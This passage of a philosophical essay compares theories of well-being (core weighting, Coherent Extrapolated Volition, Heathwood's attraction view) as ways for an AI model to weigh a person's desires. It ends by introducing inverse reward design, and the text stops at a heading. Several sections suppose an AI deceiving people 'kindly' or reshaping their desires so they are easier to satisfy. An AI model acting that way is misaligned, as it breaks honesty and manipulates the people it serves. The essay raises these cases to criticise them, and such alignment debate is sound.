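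Tiberius treats valuing as a pattern of emotion, motivation and judgement. Someone who values being a parent plans to spend time with her child, feels disappointed when she misses the child's ballet recital, and considers how well she is doing as a parent when she thinks about how her life is going. People's values are not always this well coordinated, and some are more central than others. On Tiberius's theory, a person's life goes well to the extent that she fulfils values that suit her emotions, that she can realise together, and that she sees as making her life go well. Tiberius can therefore criticise one value by reference to the rest. A man who mainly values work and family would probably be worse off if he gave up either for the other, partly because working all the time would damage his health and might not even advance his career.

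The University of Kansas reported in *New philosophical theory of personal well-being introduced in latest ‘Oxford Handbook’* (2026) that Raibley and Tiberius have written a joint statement of the values-based theory. They hold that it is directly good for people to prize things in an unconflicted way, with their motives, judgements and feelings aligned, and to realise these values through their own agency. Raibley gives the example of someone who could spend the same money at a casino, on a status symbol or on a family holiday. He argues that if well-being were only a matter of satisfying preferences, all three could be equally good for her. Noggle could agree that the three are not equally good, but he does not require people to be unconflicted about their core desires.

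### Small pleasures

A theory built on lasting concerns may give too little weight to small, passing pleasures. Raibley raises this problem for his own view with the case of a shopper who sees some good apples, suddenly wants one, and buys and eats it. This surely does the shopper a little good, even if no deep value is involved. The sunbather in Raibley's earlier paper, who enjoys the warmth, the sea air and the sound of the surf, also seems slightly better off for her afternoon.

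Noggle could reply that pleasure is one of the innate core desires, so the apple does serve the core. His list of innate desires also helps with a problem case for Tiberius's theory. Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews' *Well-Being as Value Fulfillment*, a review of her 2018 book, describes someone who is so depressed that she values nothing. Her life is clearly going badly, but she has no values for it to frustrate. If everyone has core desires for love and pleasure, her life may be frustrating those. But Nadia's cigarettes may give her pleasure too. If pleasure is part of the core, a connection to the core no longer distinguishes an apple from a cigarette, and Noggle would have to compare how much each serves or damages everything else Nadia cares about.

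Raibley revises his theory so that well-being consists in functioning well as an agent. Buying an apple because one wants it is a small success in pursuing a goal, and he counts it as directly beneficial so long as it does not conflict with the person's values. But the benefit seems to lie in the taste. Someone handed a slice before thinking of buying an apple would presumably gain as much. For such cases, Raibley also argues that enjoyment benefits people directly when it forms part of being in generally good spirits. This covers a sunbather whose afternoon makes her more cheerful, but not obviously one who enjoys the afternoon just as much and is no happier overall.

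A better reply keeps Raibley's condition that minor desires must not conflict with a person's values, and drops his explanation of why satisfying them is good. Noggle's argument requires a desire to reflect or respond to a person's deepest concerns. The desire for an apple is a counterexample if this means that a desire must serve those concerns, but not if it means only that the desire must be compatible with them, since anyone can want an apple without losing their core. The weaker condition still excludes the neo-Nazi's desires, and it excludes Nadia's craving to the extent that smoking threatens her health and her ability to look after her brother. It does not determine how much the desire for an apple counts. A defender would have to add that desires count for more the closer they lie to the core, so that a long series of small pleasures does not outweigh the things someone lives for.

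### From "part of me" to "good for me"

Satisfying a desire might not be good for someone, even if the desire helps to make her who she is. Raibley discusses Claudia, Daniel Haybron's fictional attorney, who cares more about wealth and status than about happiness. She has plenty of both, but she is anxious, short-tempered and mildly depressed. She has made no mistake of fact or reasoning, and no amount of happiness would persuade her to accept an average income and social standing. Nomy Arpaly describes a woman with severe anorexia who walks away from a piece of cake with a sense of dignity. She also describes Lynn, who is horrified to discover that she is a lesbian and regards her desires for women as alien.

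Lynn's case is a problem mainly for theories that rely on what people identify with. Noggle expects people's approval of their own desires to usually reflect their core, but when the two differ, he takes the core to show who the person is. Lynn's desire for love is presumably part of her core whether or not she approves of its direction, and avoiding other women all her life would frustrate it.

For the woman with anorexia, the best reply is to look at everything else she cares about. Tiberius points out that the value of thinness conflicts with physical and mental health, and even with staying alive, which is a precondition for fulfilling any value. Raibley argues that health and good spirits are directly good for people because they underlie the ability to realise values of any kind. He still has to concede that the woman gains something by realising a value each time she refuses food,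 although the act is also directly bad for her in other ways. Claudia is a harder case because, by her own ranking, she is getting what matters most. Raibley answers that her values do not respond to her experience as a well-functioning agent's would. That may be true, but it relies on a standard for how people should form values that Claudia might not accept.

Noggle defends deriving a person's good from her self by comparing a life to a game. A chess player has no use for a move that would be good in checkers, and similarly we have to judge how well a life is going by the concerns of the person living it. Which game to play is a separate question. Someone choosing between becoming an underpaid social worker and a wealthy drug dealer has to think about what kind of person to be, and considerations of well-being will not settle that. So Claudia may be playing her game well even if it is a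 poor game. The comparison shows that someone else's concerns are the wrong standard for her life, but not that her core concerns are the whole of the right one. The rules of chess define a good move completely, whereas Claudia's anxiety seems bad for her however little importance she gives it.

Self-sacrifice raises another problem for the same step. Raibley imagines a 29-year-old dissident who values democratic reform above everything else and joins a public protest, knowing that she will spend years in prison. If satisfying her deepest concern is what makes her well off, it is hard to see what she has sacrificed. Raibley's main answer is that prison may keep her from realising so many other values that the protest leaves her worse off over her whole life. But she might be so devoted to reform that she would stop caring about anything if she stayed at home. The protest could then be the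 best option for her, and Raibley suggests that it would still be a sacrifice, because she would lose happiness, health and the company of other people. This reply again treats some things as good for her independently of their place among her concerns.

Noggle also has a reason for giving weight to core desires that does not depend on their being good for the person. He takes from Kant the idea that persons are ends in themselves. If a person's convictions and commitments partly constitute her, respecting her means giving them special weight, and more weight to those that are more constitutive of her. An assistant could help Nadia look after her brother for this reason, without claiming that it makes her better off. If it steered her away from him for the sake of her comfort, it would wrong her even if it were right about her well-being. It is less clear what this respect requires for the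 woman with anorexia, since the desire that is harming her may also be one around which she has organised her life.

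## Letting the person's own wishes about their wishes decide: coherent extrapolated volition

The woman with anorexia may have her own view of which of her desires an AI should serve. One proposal is to let that view decide, once the AI has worked out what her view would be if she were better informed and closer to the person she wants to be. Yudkowsky (2004) proposed this in *Coherent Extrapolated Volition* as a goal for an extremely powerful AI acting for all of humanity. Most of the proposal also applies to a single person, and he explains it using an invented man called Fred.

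### Fred and the diamond

Fred wants a diamond that is in one of two boxes. He guesses box A and asks for it, but the diamond is in box B. Yudkowsky calls Fred's choice of box A his "decision" and the sense in which he wants box B his "volition". Yudkowsky gives reasons why handing Fred box A would not really help him. Fred would be disappointed when he opened it and would wish he had chosen box B. He wanted box A only because he thought it held the diamond, and he would have asked for box B if he had known the diamond was there.

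These reasons all favor box B, but in other cases they can favor different choices. More information would not stop Nadia from reaching for a cigarette, yet she may regret each one she smokes. Fred's volition also doesn't determine how to help him. A friend could tell him where the diamond is, quietly move it into box A, or let him make the mistake so that he chooses more carefully next time.

Knowing more corrects errors of fact, and thinking faster corrects errors of reasoning. Yudkowsky imagines someone who plans to reach a banana with an elaborate system of ropes and sticks. After another week's thought, this person would see and prefer a simple method using only three ropes and a teddy bear. More thought also exposes a person to more arguments, and some might persuade without being valid. The article *Extrapolated volition (normative moral theory)* on Arbital, a reference site about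 AI alignment, therefore counts only arguments that meet the person's own standards for telling valid arguments from ones that merely change minds. This would rule out the irresistible but invalid arguments that worried Soares, provided the AI knew those standards before it began its search.

### Fred's hatred of Steve

Some desires would survive both corrections. Suppose Fred decides to kill Steve and says it is because Steve hurts people. An AI that could inspect Fred's mind finds that his real motive is hatred and that he made up the stated reason. It also finds that Fred believes hatred is never a good reason to kill. He hopes to become a celestial being of pure energy who hates nobody. Such beings are a myth, but the AI predicts that his wish to be free of hatred would grow stronger even after he stopped believing in them. It then works out that if Fred hated Steve less, he would be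 horrified at his earlier self. Yudkowsky concludes that killing Steve is not part of Fred's volition.

Fred's horror would prove little if he did not wish to be free of hatred. If an AI reduced Fred's love for his family, the resulting Fred might regret the years he had spent on them, but that would not show that he should spend less time with them now. The AI may extrapolate towards less hatred but not towards less love because Fred himself wants to hate less.

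This lets CEV settle which character the improved person should have, which the fully informed advisor could not. The AI changes Fred's character only in the directions he would choose, so it does not have to consider his life from the standpoint of everyone he could become. It gives no weight to the views of the neo-Nazi he could become unless he wishes to become one.

### Which desires to include

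Yudkowsky's definition also requires the AI to extrapolate people's wishes in the way they would want it done. He takes this to mean that a person's volition should reflect only the desires and traits that the person would want it to reflect. The AI therefore has to establish whether a person wants a given desire included before it works out their volition. It would include Nadia's concern for her brother, because she wants it to, but ignore her craving for cigarettes, however strong, because she wishes she did not have it.

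It is less clear whether the AI should consult Nadia as she is now or as she would be if she were better informed. If it follows her present opinion, it will leave out her wish to sing, even if she disapproves of that wish only because she is mistaken about her brother. To follow her better-informed opinion, it must already have extrapolated her to some extent, before knowing which of her desires to use.

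Yudkowsky saw that the procedure could not presuppose its own result. His example was that you can't find out what the nonsense word "flongy" means by asking how you would define it if you were flongier. But you can ask how you would define wisdom if you knew more and thought faster. The AI can then ask how that wiser version of you would define it, and continue until the answers stop changing. On this reading, the AI improves knowledge and reasoning first, because it can do so without already having decided which desires are really Nadia's, and it would probably readmit her wish to sing.

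Yudkowsky was willing, however, to let the AI try a second order of evaluation if the first produced no coherent answer. That would not help Nadia, because both orders might produce coherent answers, one with the singing and one without.

### Spread, muddle and distance

The further an AI extrapolates, the less reliable its conclusions are likely to be. Yudkowsky proposed three rough measures of this, which he expected to replace with something better.

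Spread is how unpredictable your extrapolated wishes are, as when there is a 30% chance that you will want a banana tomorrow. Muddle is how much those wishes contradict each other. You would be muddled about the banana if you would complain about not getting it but wouldn't want it once you had it. Distance depends on how firm the steps of the extrapolation are and how hard it would be to explain the result to you now. At a short distance, you would readily agree with the result once someone explained it. At a medium distance, it would seem obvious to you, but only after long education and argument. At a long distance, you would find it incomprehensible.

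Fred's wish for box B is at a short distance, and his rejection of the murder is at a medium one. Yudkowsky suspects that if people routinely altered their own minds, the second would seem as short as the first, because regret after such a change would be as familiar as regret on opening an empty box. Taking account of a person's wish to be better can reduce spread. For example, someone who can't decide between Detroit and Salt Lake City might predictably move to Australia if they were a nicer person. It can also increase spread, because someone who doesn't know what kind of person to become may be uncertain about many other choices too.

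All three measures weaken a conclusion, and they weaken it faster when it recommends doing something than when it warns against doing something. Suppose there is an 80% chance that people's very distant future selves would place enormous value on cheesecake, for reasons nobody today could understand. Yudkowsky thinks this may be a poor reason to fill people's lives with cheesecake now, but probably a good reason to stop them from destroying the cheesecakes that exist. Preventing one specific thing rules out far fewer futures than bringing it about. If the uncertainty is too great, the AI should leave the question open, call a programmer or shut itself down rather than guess.

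Under this rule, an assistant should not steer Nadia away from looking after her brother just because some remote version of her would prefer music. It could give more weight to that version's warning against one sacrifice, such as selling her home. Rephrasing the advice as "don't look after your brother" would not get round the rule, because that would exclude most of her current life.

Later in the same essay, Yudkowsky questioned these safeguards. He worried that his rules about how much support a conclusion needs would make it too hard to replace the programmers' first procedure with a better one. He decided that the rules might belong in the world CEV produced rather than in its starting design, and that he would keep them in the design only if they did not get in the way.

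### From one person to many

To apply the method to humanity, an AI would extrapolate people together, because they influence one another as they develop, and would act only where their wishes agree. Yudkowsky would give a wish more weight when the people who hold it have stronger emotions or a more settled philosophy, so a weak and muddled preference held by 60% of people might lose to a strong and clear one held by 10%. It should also be easier to block an agreement than to create one. According to Arbital's *Coherent extrapolated volition (alignment target)*, a small group that strongly opposed harming animals could therefore prevail, as long as most other people gained little from the harm.

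Strength and settledness affect how much a wish counts, but neither is the same as centrality. A settled philosophy probably is central to a person, whereas the addict in Parfit's example has an extremely strong desire that supports nothing else in their life. CEV keeps such a desire from dominating only if the person doesn't want it included. If an addict approved of the addiction, and would still approve after extrapolation, the desire could influence the result at full strength.

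### Frankfurt's two addicts

Arbital's article on extrapolated volition names Railton's ideal advisor among the idea's closest philosophical ancestors. It does not list Harry Frankfurt, but asking whether a person wants a desire included in the extrapolation closely resembles his account of second-order desires. In *Freedom of the Will and the Concept of a Person*, Frankfurt (1971) described two drug addicts who always give in to their craving. One hates his addiction and struggles against it. He wants both to take the drug and to refrain, and he wants the second desire to determine what he does. The other, whom Frankfurt calls a wanton, does not care which desire wins. By taking sides, the unwilling addict makes one desire more truly his own and distances himself from the other, so he can say that the force that makes him take the drug is not his own.

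Wanting to have a desire is different from wanting to act on it. Frankfurt imagines a doctor who treats addicts and wants to crave their drug so that he can understand them better, but does not want to take it. An AI that asked him only which desires he wanted to have might supply him with the drug. Yudkowsky avoids this mistake by asking which desires the person wants the AI to take into account.

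The wanton poses a different problem because he has no opinion about his desires for the AI to consult. Frankfurt counted all very young children as wantons. Yudkowsky worried that an infant's volition, extrapolated in isolation, might not include growing up into an ordinary human being, and that people with Alzheimer's disease might not want what others would regard as rescue. His solution was to let the wishes of the rest of humanity influence what happens to them, which is impossible when an AI extrapolates only one person. If Jaworska is right that such people still care about things, a method based on core desires can be used for them even though the method based on approval cannot.

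### Why trust the higher desire?

A desire about a desire is itself a desire, so if Nadia's craving needs her approval before it can count, it seems that the approval should need approval too, and so on without end. Frankfurt accepted that the series has no theoretical limit and that people can be capricious and irresponsible when they decide which desires they want to act on. Watson objected in *Free Agency* that someone might be as thoughtless about these higher desires as the wanton is about the lower ones.

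Frankfurt answered that a person can commit to a desire so decisively that no further question arises. This may explain how the series ends, but not why we should trust the result, since someone can commit to a whim just as decisively.

CEV offers a better reply, because it does not trust a desire merely for being of a higher order. The AI also exposes Nadia's wish to be rid of her craving to facts, to arguments and to her other wishes. We can describe the aim with a simple formula. Let S be the set of desires that the AI counts, and let R(S) be the set that Nadia would want it to count if it extrapolated her from S. The AI repeats the process until it finds a set S* for which

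R(S*) = S*

At that point, she approves of all the desires used to work out what she approves of. Yudkowsky says we have no further standard for judging the whole set, since he can judge the things that move him only by other things that move him.

This seems a good answer to the regress, but more than one set of desires may satisfy the formula. A woman drawn to both a monastery and a business career might exclude her ambition if the AI started from her devotion, and vice versa. Yudkowsky conceded that different reasonable starting definitions of volition might likewise lead to different stable ones, and he was prepared to accept any of them that led to a good world. That may be a sensible attitude to the future of humanity, but it is less satisfactory for this woman, who wanted to know which life was really hers.

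### When approval and the core disagree

Noggle avoids the regress by giving the core priority when it conflicts with what a person approves of, because the core's authority does not depend on approval from any higher level. His view also explains why higher-order desires often seem to express the person better than the desires they are about. Higher-order desires usually draw on the core, as Nadia's dislike of her craving probably does.

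Suppose Nadia spends a week reading books about self-reliance and begins to wish that she cared less about her brother. An AI that followed her current wishes about her wishes would stop counting her concern for him, even though it organises her life. Noggle would treat the new wish as a passing mood. A defender of CEV can reply, probably correctly, that the wish would disappear once the AI extrapolated her volition. But CEV then needs an elaborate prediction to reach a conclusion that Noggle draws from the way she already lives.

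Fred is a harder case for Noggle if his hatred of Steve has determined where he lives, what work he does and who his friends are for ten years, while he seldom thinks about his hope of being free of it. The hatred then seems to belong to his core and the hope to the periphery, so if the core takes priority, killing Steve would count as helping Fred.

Noggle's best reply uses Rosati's example of a man Noggle calls Randy, who has organised his life around the novelist Ayn Rand's philosophy of selfishness. Randy is lonely and longs for friends, but his principles make him rude and dogmatic. Noggle says that friendship may be one of Randy's core values even though he hasn't fully realised it. If so, he may have to give up one of two core values, and the rest of his core will help him decide which. Fred's hope could likewise be a core desire that he is only beginning to notice.

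That reply works if the hope would deepen as Yudkowsky supposes. But then the evidence that the hope belongs to Fred's core would come from how Fred would develop, not from what now depends on it, so Noggle would be relying on the kind of extrapolation his theory was meant to limit. If the hope would never deepen, the two approaches disagree, and it is hard to say which describes Fred better. Our horror at murder doesn't help much in deciding. Yudkowsky says he would refuse to kill Steve whatever Fred's volition turned out to be, and that he raises the case only to ask what would count as helping Fred.

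### CEV and core weighting compared

The table compares CEV, as applied to one person, with core weighting, the approach that holds core desires fixed and corrects the rest.

| | CEV for one person | Core weighting |
|---|---|---|
| What it starts from | A model of the whole mind, including hidden motives and wishes about wishes | The person's network of beliefs and desires, and how much depends on each |
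| Which desires have authority | Those the person would want the AI to count | Those around which the person's other desires are organised |
| What it may change | Beliefs, reasoning, character, core desires and the procedure itself | Peripheral beliefs and desires, and a core desire only if it conflicts with the rest of the core |
| What stops it | The answers stop changing, or become too uncertain or remote to act on | Any further change would cost the person their core |

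Under either method, the advisor would tell Nadia to forget the night job. Both methods would also discount her craving, but for different reasons, and the difference would matter if she came to accept her smoking. CEV would then count the craving unless a better-informed Nadia would still object to it, whereas core weighting would still give it little weight because so little depends on it. The methods differ most over her brother. CEV could set aside her concern for him if she would want that after enough reflection. Core weighting could do so only if the concern conflicted with other things at the centre of her life.

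CEV and core weighting also go wrong in different ways. In CEV, each round of extrapolation helps determine how the next one proceeds, so an early error can grow. Nadia could not easily catch the error, because a conclusion at a long distance is by definition one she can't understand. Core weighting takes fewer steps and stays closer to what she can recognise, but it may preserve a core that harms her. The woman with anorexia takes pride in refusing food, so an AI that simply asked her might include this harmful desire. CEV does better in her case, as long as she would come to wish she were free of the illness.

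Core weighting seems the safer default for an assistant acting for one person. The person's wishes about her wishes would still be useful evidence of what her core contains, and a reason to look again if they conflicted with it.

### CEV as a target today

CEV is still a common reference point in discussions of what goal an advanced AI should have. LessWrong's entry *Coherent Extrapolated Volition*, last revised in April 2026, presents it as an argument against explicitly programming our supposed desires into an AI. CEV's supporters do not recommend it for a first attempt. Arbital suggests that the first very capable AI should carry out a limited task, and that CEV might be a goal for the second. Even phrases such as "know more" are complicated and depend on values, so an AI might have to learn to understand what people mean before anyone could tell it to carry out CEV.

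A serious objection concerns how to combine people's wishes. Thomas Cederborg examined Bostrom's parliament, in which the delegates bargain from a starting point where each has an equal chance of becoming dictator. In a note added to Arbital's article in 2023, Yudkowsky accepted the objection and illustrated it with numbers. Suppose that 1% of people truly want to create a hell for everyone else, and that this hell would be 100 times as bad as the best outcome would be good. If the best outcome is worth 1 to everyone else, the expected value of a random dictator for them is at most

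0.99 × 1 − 0.01 × 100 = −0.01

This is slightly worse than getting nothing. The majority would therefore be better off handing over all the world's resources in return for a promise of no hell. Yudkowsky concluded that anyone who might miss this problem, possibly including himself, could not be trusted to implement CEV. The same flaw could affect a parliament of one person's possible selves if a few of them wanted to ruin the lives of the others.

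Researchers also disagree about whether such problems deserve attention now. In a 2025 discussion of *A problem shared by many different alignment targets*, its author argued for analysing proposals to derive an AI's goal from the whole population. One reader accepted most of the author's points but thought such analysis unimportant, and considered a pause in AI development too unlikely to be worth thinking about.

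Kazeev and Phan (2026), in *Position: Align AI to Our Aspirations, Not Our Flaws*, object that CEV is "volitional all the way down". Its only standard of correctness is what idealised people would want, so nobody can apply it without solving the whole problem of extrapolation. They propose that an AI should aim at competence within fixed limits of accuracy, honesty and lawfulness. They point out that CEV already presupposes accuracy and competence, since it asks what people would want if they knew more and thought better. But CEV does not require honesty. If it found that idealised people would approve of some kindly deception, the AI would deceive people, which Kazeev and Phan would forbid.

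Yudkowsky resisted fixed rules of this kind in 2004, predicting that if he wrote down ten inalienable rights, he would get at least three wrong. That risk is a strong reason not to write down a complete list of human values, but a weaker reason to reject a rule of honesty, which people can follow without having settled the rest of ethics. A rule of honesty limits how an AI may act but doesn't determine which desires are central, so designers could combine it with either CEV or core weighting. It would stop an assistant from lying to Nadia about her brother's health even if the assistant concluded that a wiser Nadia would approve of the lie.

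Another recent proposal keeps the idea of second-order desires but relies on a person's actual consent. In *Positive Alignment*, Laukkonen, Krier and colleagues (2026) want users to be able to authorise an AI to help align their immediate actions with their higher-order goals. They contrast this with a system in which someone else defines or enforces those goals, and they would also let people choose an AI that simply follows instructions. Nadia could ask such an assistant to help her resist cigarettes, and neither of them would need to predict what an idealised Nadia would say. But she would probably never ask it to encourage her singing, because she thinks that wish is too frivolous to mention.

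## Counting every felt attraction, with no ranking by depth

The thought of singing on stage delights Nadia, even though she thinks the wish is frivolous. For Heathwood, the delight is enough to make the wish count towards her well-being. He counts desires about oneself or other people, and about one afternoon or a whole life, whether or not the person approves of them. Unlike Noggle, he does not rank desires by their place in the self. One desire counts for more than another only if the person feels it more strongly.

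One argument for this view is that restrictions on desires tend to leave out too much. Heathwood points out that if the only desires that counted were those people approve of having, nothing could make life go well for people who, like Frankfurt's wanton, have no opinions about their own desires. A theory limited to desires about one's own life would exclude a fan's wish for her team to win, although she may want this as intensely as anything for herself.

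Correcting desires may also be unnecessary. Heathwood (2005), in *The Problem of Defective Desires*, defends a simple theory that adds up everything a person wants for its own sake:

well-being = total strength of satisfied desires − total strength of frustrated desires

Suppose a thirsty man wants to drink from a river and doesn't know that it is polluted. Drinking is good for him in itself, because it satisfies an intense desire. But the illness that follows frustrates many later desires, so his total is lower than if he had stayed thirsty for a while. The theory therefore implies that he shouldn't drink, without asking what a better-informed version of him would want. The same reasoning covers the cherry pie. An advisor still needs the facts to predict the totals, but the facts don't change which desires count. (Heathwood doubted this simple theory for a different reason, which is that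 it counts some desires as satisfied even when the person never finds out.)

He treats talk of a person's "true self" similarly. He thinks that saying a desire conflicts with someone's true self can only mean that it conflicts with many of her other desires. Satisfying it would frustrate those others, and the total would already include that loss. This is a serious challenge to core weighting. If so many of Nadia's wishes depend on her concern for her brother, frustrating that concern already counts as a large loss, and giving it extra weight for its depth looks like counting the same loss twice.

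### Two senses of "want"

The simple theory has trouble with things that people are disposed to pursue but that seem to do nothing for them. To solve this, Heathwood distinguishes two senses of "want". He takes an example from Justin Gosling, who imagines finishing a morning's work and longing to go for a walk. Then a deeply depressed acquaintance sends him a note, and with a sinking heart Gosling goes to see him instead. In one sense Gosling most wanted to make the visit, because he freely chose it, but in another sense he didn't want to make it at all.

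In the first, behavioural sense, a desire is just a disposition to act, and its strength depends on which things the person would choose over others. In the second sense, wanting something means being genuinely attracted to it. The person finds it appealing, feels some enthusiasm for it and tends to view it with pleasure, and the strength of the desire is the degree of this appeal. Heathwood doesn't claim to define either sense strictly. He argues that only attractions matter to well-being, because this explains several cases that the simple theory gets wrong.

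The woman who gives her friend the last slice of pizza craves it all evening but never regrets her choice. She got the outcome she most wanted in the behavioural sense, so the simple theory seems to imply that she acted in her own interest. On Heathwood's view, she gave up something that appealed to her for something that did not. He doesn't need to exclude altruistic desires to get this result. If she would have enjoyed her friend's pleasure and felt guilty about eating the slice herself, giving it away could have been best for her too.

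Warren Quinn imagined a man whose strange state disposes him to turn on any radio he sees that is off. He doesn't want to hear anything, and turning on radios holds no appeal for him. Heathwood concludes that turning them on does him no good. The same may be true of the addict with the daily injections in Parfit's *What Makes Someone's Life Go Best* (1984). If the drug does appeal to the addict, Heathwood accepts that taking it is good for them. Since the drug has no bad effects, he thinks giving someone this "addiction" is more like introducing them to a new food they come to love.

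The next case is a smoker who has resolved to quit and spends a month resisting almost constant cravings. In the behavioural sense, what he wants most at every moment is not to smoke, and he gets what he wants. On a theory that counts behavioural desires, this was a good month, but he would say it was terrible. Heathwood explains that smoking attracts him and abstaining does not, so the month is bad in itself even if quitting later saves him from cancer. If he died of an unrelated aneurysm at the end of the month, he would have been better off smoking.

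Heathwood's last case comes from Fred Feldman. Lois is looking at a dinosaur skeleton in a museum when she overhears someone say how horrible it would be if one of those things ate you. She agrees, and so acquires a desire not to be eaten by a dinosaur. She would give up almost anything else she wants that day to satisfy it, so if choices determined the strength of desires, overhearing the remark would have greatly benefited her. But she knows there is no danger and feels nothing about it, so on Heathwood's view the remark doesn't benefit her.

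Suppose a perfectly calm being plays chess and aims to win, but has no enthusiasm for winning and wouldn't mind losing. Heathwood says that winning does this being no good, just as it did the chess computer Deep Blue no good. Counting only attractions might therefore seem to exclude too much, but Heathwood suspects that people who disagree with him about this case are picturing someone like Spock from *Star Trek*, who does care about things.

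### Desires about one's life as a whole

Parfit instead concluded from his addict example that we should count only global desires, which are about a person's whole life or a part of it considered as a whole. The addict would have preferred not to become addicted and would now prefer to be free of the drug. Those preferences are global, so they count, but the daily desires for an injection do not.

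He considered a simpler repair, ignoring any desire that a person would prefer not to have, but rejected it because of how it treats pain. Someone in agony wants the agony to stop and would rather not have that desire, since she would lose it if the agony ended. Ignoring the desire would imply that agony isn't bad for her. CEV avoids this problem because she would presumably want an AI to take the desire into account for as long as she had it.

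Parfit also compared fifty years of love, happiness and great achievement with an endless life, barely worth living, that contains a few small pleasures a day. If we add up satisfied desires, the endless life must eventually overtake the fifty years. Parfit didn't believe the endless life would be better, and he expected to globally prefer the fifty years whichever life he led.

Heathwood, in *An Opinionated Guide to “What Makes Someone’s Life Go Best”*, replies that it is unclear which desires are global. Parfit's early hope of becoming a philosopher was not about his whole life, yet few desires seem bigger. The addict could also consider each morning's injection "as a whole". Heathwood also asks why global desires should prevail. Someone with a severe religious upbringing might wish her life were free of certain innocent pleasures she regularly enjoys. It would be best for her to lose the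 aversion, but if she can't, he thinks she is better off having the pleasures and putting up with a weaker frustration. This example is also a problem for core weighting, since such an upbringing can put the aversion at the centre of a person's life.

Against the comparison of the two lives, Heathwood argues by small steps. A hundred years that are each about 95% as good as Parfit's fifty seem better than the fifty. Two hundred years at 95% of that quality seem better again. After *n* steps, the total value of the life is

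(2 × 0.95)ⁿ = 1.9ⁿ

times the original, so it keeps growing although each year is worth less and less. If every life in the series is better than the one before, the long drab life is better than the fifty excellent years.

The argument is weakest where it assumes that every step is a small loss. Love and achievement have to disappear somewhere in the series, and a person who lives for them need not accept that losing the last of them makes each year only 5% worse. A defender of core weighting can reject the argument at that step, though it would be hard to say exactly which step that is.

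### Grass counting and other odd desires

A theory that counts every attraction must also count very strange ones. The standard example is a man who wants to spend his time counting blades of grass in lawns and park squares. Critics of desire theories often take it as obvious that this could not be good for anyone. Bruckner (2016), in *Quirky Desires and Well-Being*, argues that it could be, provided the man could explain, if asked, what he sees in it. Others must be able to understand the attraction but need not share it. He might say that counting grass is soothing, like walking on a beach.

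Bruckner applies the same test to ordinary desires. If a woman who watches the sunset every evening can say only that it is a habit, he sees no reason to think that watching it does her any good. An explanation must also be true and make sense of the desire. A person who wants to operate a jackhammer because it is relaxing must explain further.

John Rawls introduced the grass counter in 1971. As Bruckner points out, Rawls argued that counting grass really is good for this man, because he organises everything he does around it. He even solves difficult mathematical problems for a fee to support himself. Core weighting would therefore give his desire great weight. Another of Bruckner's examples better tests whether small desires deserve weight. A person wants to knock down as many icicles as possible before they melt, because he loves hearing them crash. Nothing else in his life need depend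 on this, but it is hard to deny that an afternoon of it does him some good.

Bruckner's own condition seems too strict. He describes a woman who wants to walk on the beach but can't say what she sees in it or confirm any explanation others suggest. He concludes that the walk is not good for her, which is hard to believe if she comes home happy. He also accepts that his account doesn't apply to infants, although food is good for them. It would be better to treat an explanation as evidence of attraction, since it would help distinguish Quinn's man from someone who loves the radio. An assistant could ask Nadia what she sees in singing, and her answer might show how much the idea appeals to her even if she called it silly.

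### What choices leave out

Revealed preferences are desires in the behavioural sense. Heathwood says attractions are harder to measure because choices can "float free" of them, but he adds that a theory of well-being isn't true just because what it counts is easy to measure. If he is right, an AI that infers a utility function from choices alone may be learning the wrong kind of desire. It would conclude that Quinn's man values working radios and that Gosling prefers gloomy visits to country walks, and more observations of the same kind would only make it more confident.

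Even an accurate ranking of someone's preferences can leave out something that matters to her well-being. Pallies (2025), in *A Hedonic Subjectivism*, describes two violinists who play at a party and both prefer an attentive audience. One is a newcomer who expects the guests to talk through her performance but would love them to listen, so their attention would be very good for her and its absence hardly bad. The other takes attention for granted and hates being ignored, so attention would do her little good but its absence would be very bad for her. Pallies explains the difference by what each is disposed to take pleasure or displeasure in. A system that recorded only that both prefer to have the guests' attention would miss this difference.

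A system that looked only at attractions would make a different mistake by advising Gosling to go for his walk. That doesn't count against a theory of well-being, but an assistant also has to help people do things that matter to them even when those things don't appeal to them. It therefore needs to record both what attracts a person and what she is committed to, and it can't distinguish the two using only her choices.

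### Cravings that are felt as attractions

If Nadia looks forward to smoking and enjoys it, her craving is unlike the state of Quinn's man, and Heathwood's theory implies that each cigarette is good for her in itself. He discusses a similar case, a recovering heroin addict who has come to love the ritual of preparing and injecting the drug but dislikes having given in. When a dose fails to produce a high, the ritual still does the addict a little good, but the disappointment and regret probably outweigh it. Nadia's smoking could likewise be bad for her overall, because illness would frustrate so many of her later desires. An advisor using the theory could therefore tell her to quit without ranking her desires by depth.

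Some intense cravings may not be attractions at all. Heathwood cites the psychologist Kent Berridge, who argues that "wanting" can occur without "liking" and that this helps to explain addiction. On Pallies's account, if Nadia took no pleasure in smoking and only found it unpleasant to go without, cigarettes would not be good for her in this way. They would only spare her something bad, and an assistant could do the same by helping with withdrawal. But this reply doesn't cover smokers who enjoy smoking.

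For those smokers, a defender of core weighting should concede that the pleasure counts for something but deny that the strength of a feeling determines how much it counts. On a day when her brother is well, Nadia may feel as calm about his safety as Lois does about dinosaurs. Heathwood can answer that Nadia would be distraught if her brother became seriously ill, so adding up her attractions and aversions still gives an assistant good reason to protect him. That answer works only as long as she would still react that way.

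In his guide to Parfit, Heathwood describes an eccentric billionaire who offers you a new city, new friends and a new career. None of these appeals to you, and you may never see your family again. A drug will gradually make you want the new life and stop missing your old one. Your new desires would be satisfied far more often than your present ones are. Heathwood accepts that the new life would be better for you. If only your present desires counted, he argues, an unfamiliar dish that you would love could not be better for you than the dull meal you usually choose. Yet he would refuse the offer, and he doesn't think refusing would be irrational.

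Core weighting can explain refusing the drug without also rejecting the unfamiliar dish. Nadia can come to love a new food and still care about everything she does now, but the drug would take away her concern for her brother. If an AI could influence what people want and aimed to maximise satisfied attractions, it could do well by giving Nadia intense new desires that are easy to satisfy and letting her harder ones fade. Heathwood's theory would count this as improving her well-being, as long as the new desires were genuine attractions. Core weighting gives the AI a reason not to do this, even if Nadia would be delighted with the result.

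## Treating a stated wish as evidence: inverse reward design

An AI system often starts with a goal that someone has stated, not a list of that person's desires. Inverse reward design (IRD) is a method for working out what the person meant by the stated goal. Hadfield-Menell, Milli and colleagues introduced it in *Inverse Reward Design* (2017), with an algorithm and an experiment.

"Inverse Reward Design" gives the example of Alice, an engineer who wants a robot to cross lawns and dirt paths to reach a target. She writes a reward function, a rule for scoring the robot's routes, that rewards quick arrival and penalises grass. It leaves out lava because there was none where she tested the robot. A robot that follows the rule literally will drive through lava if that is the shortest route.

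### From the stated goal back to the intended one

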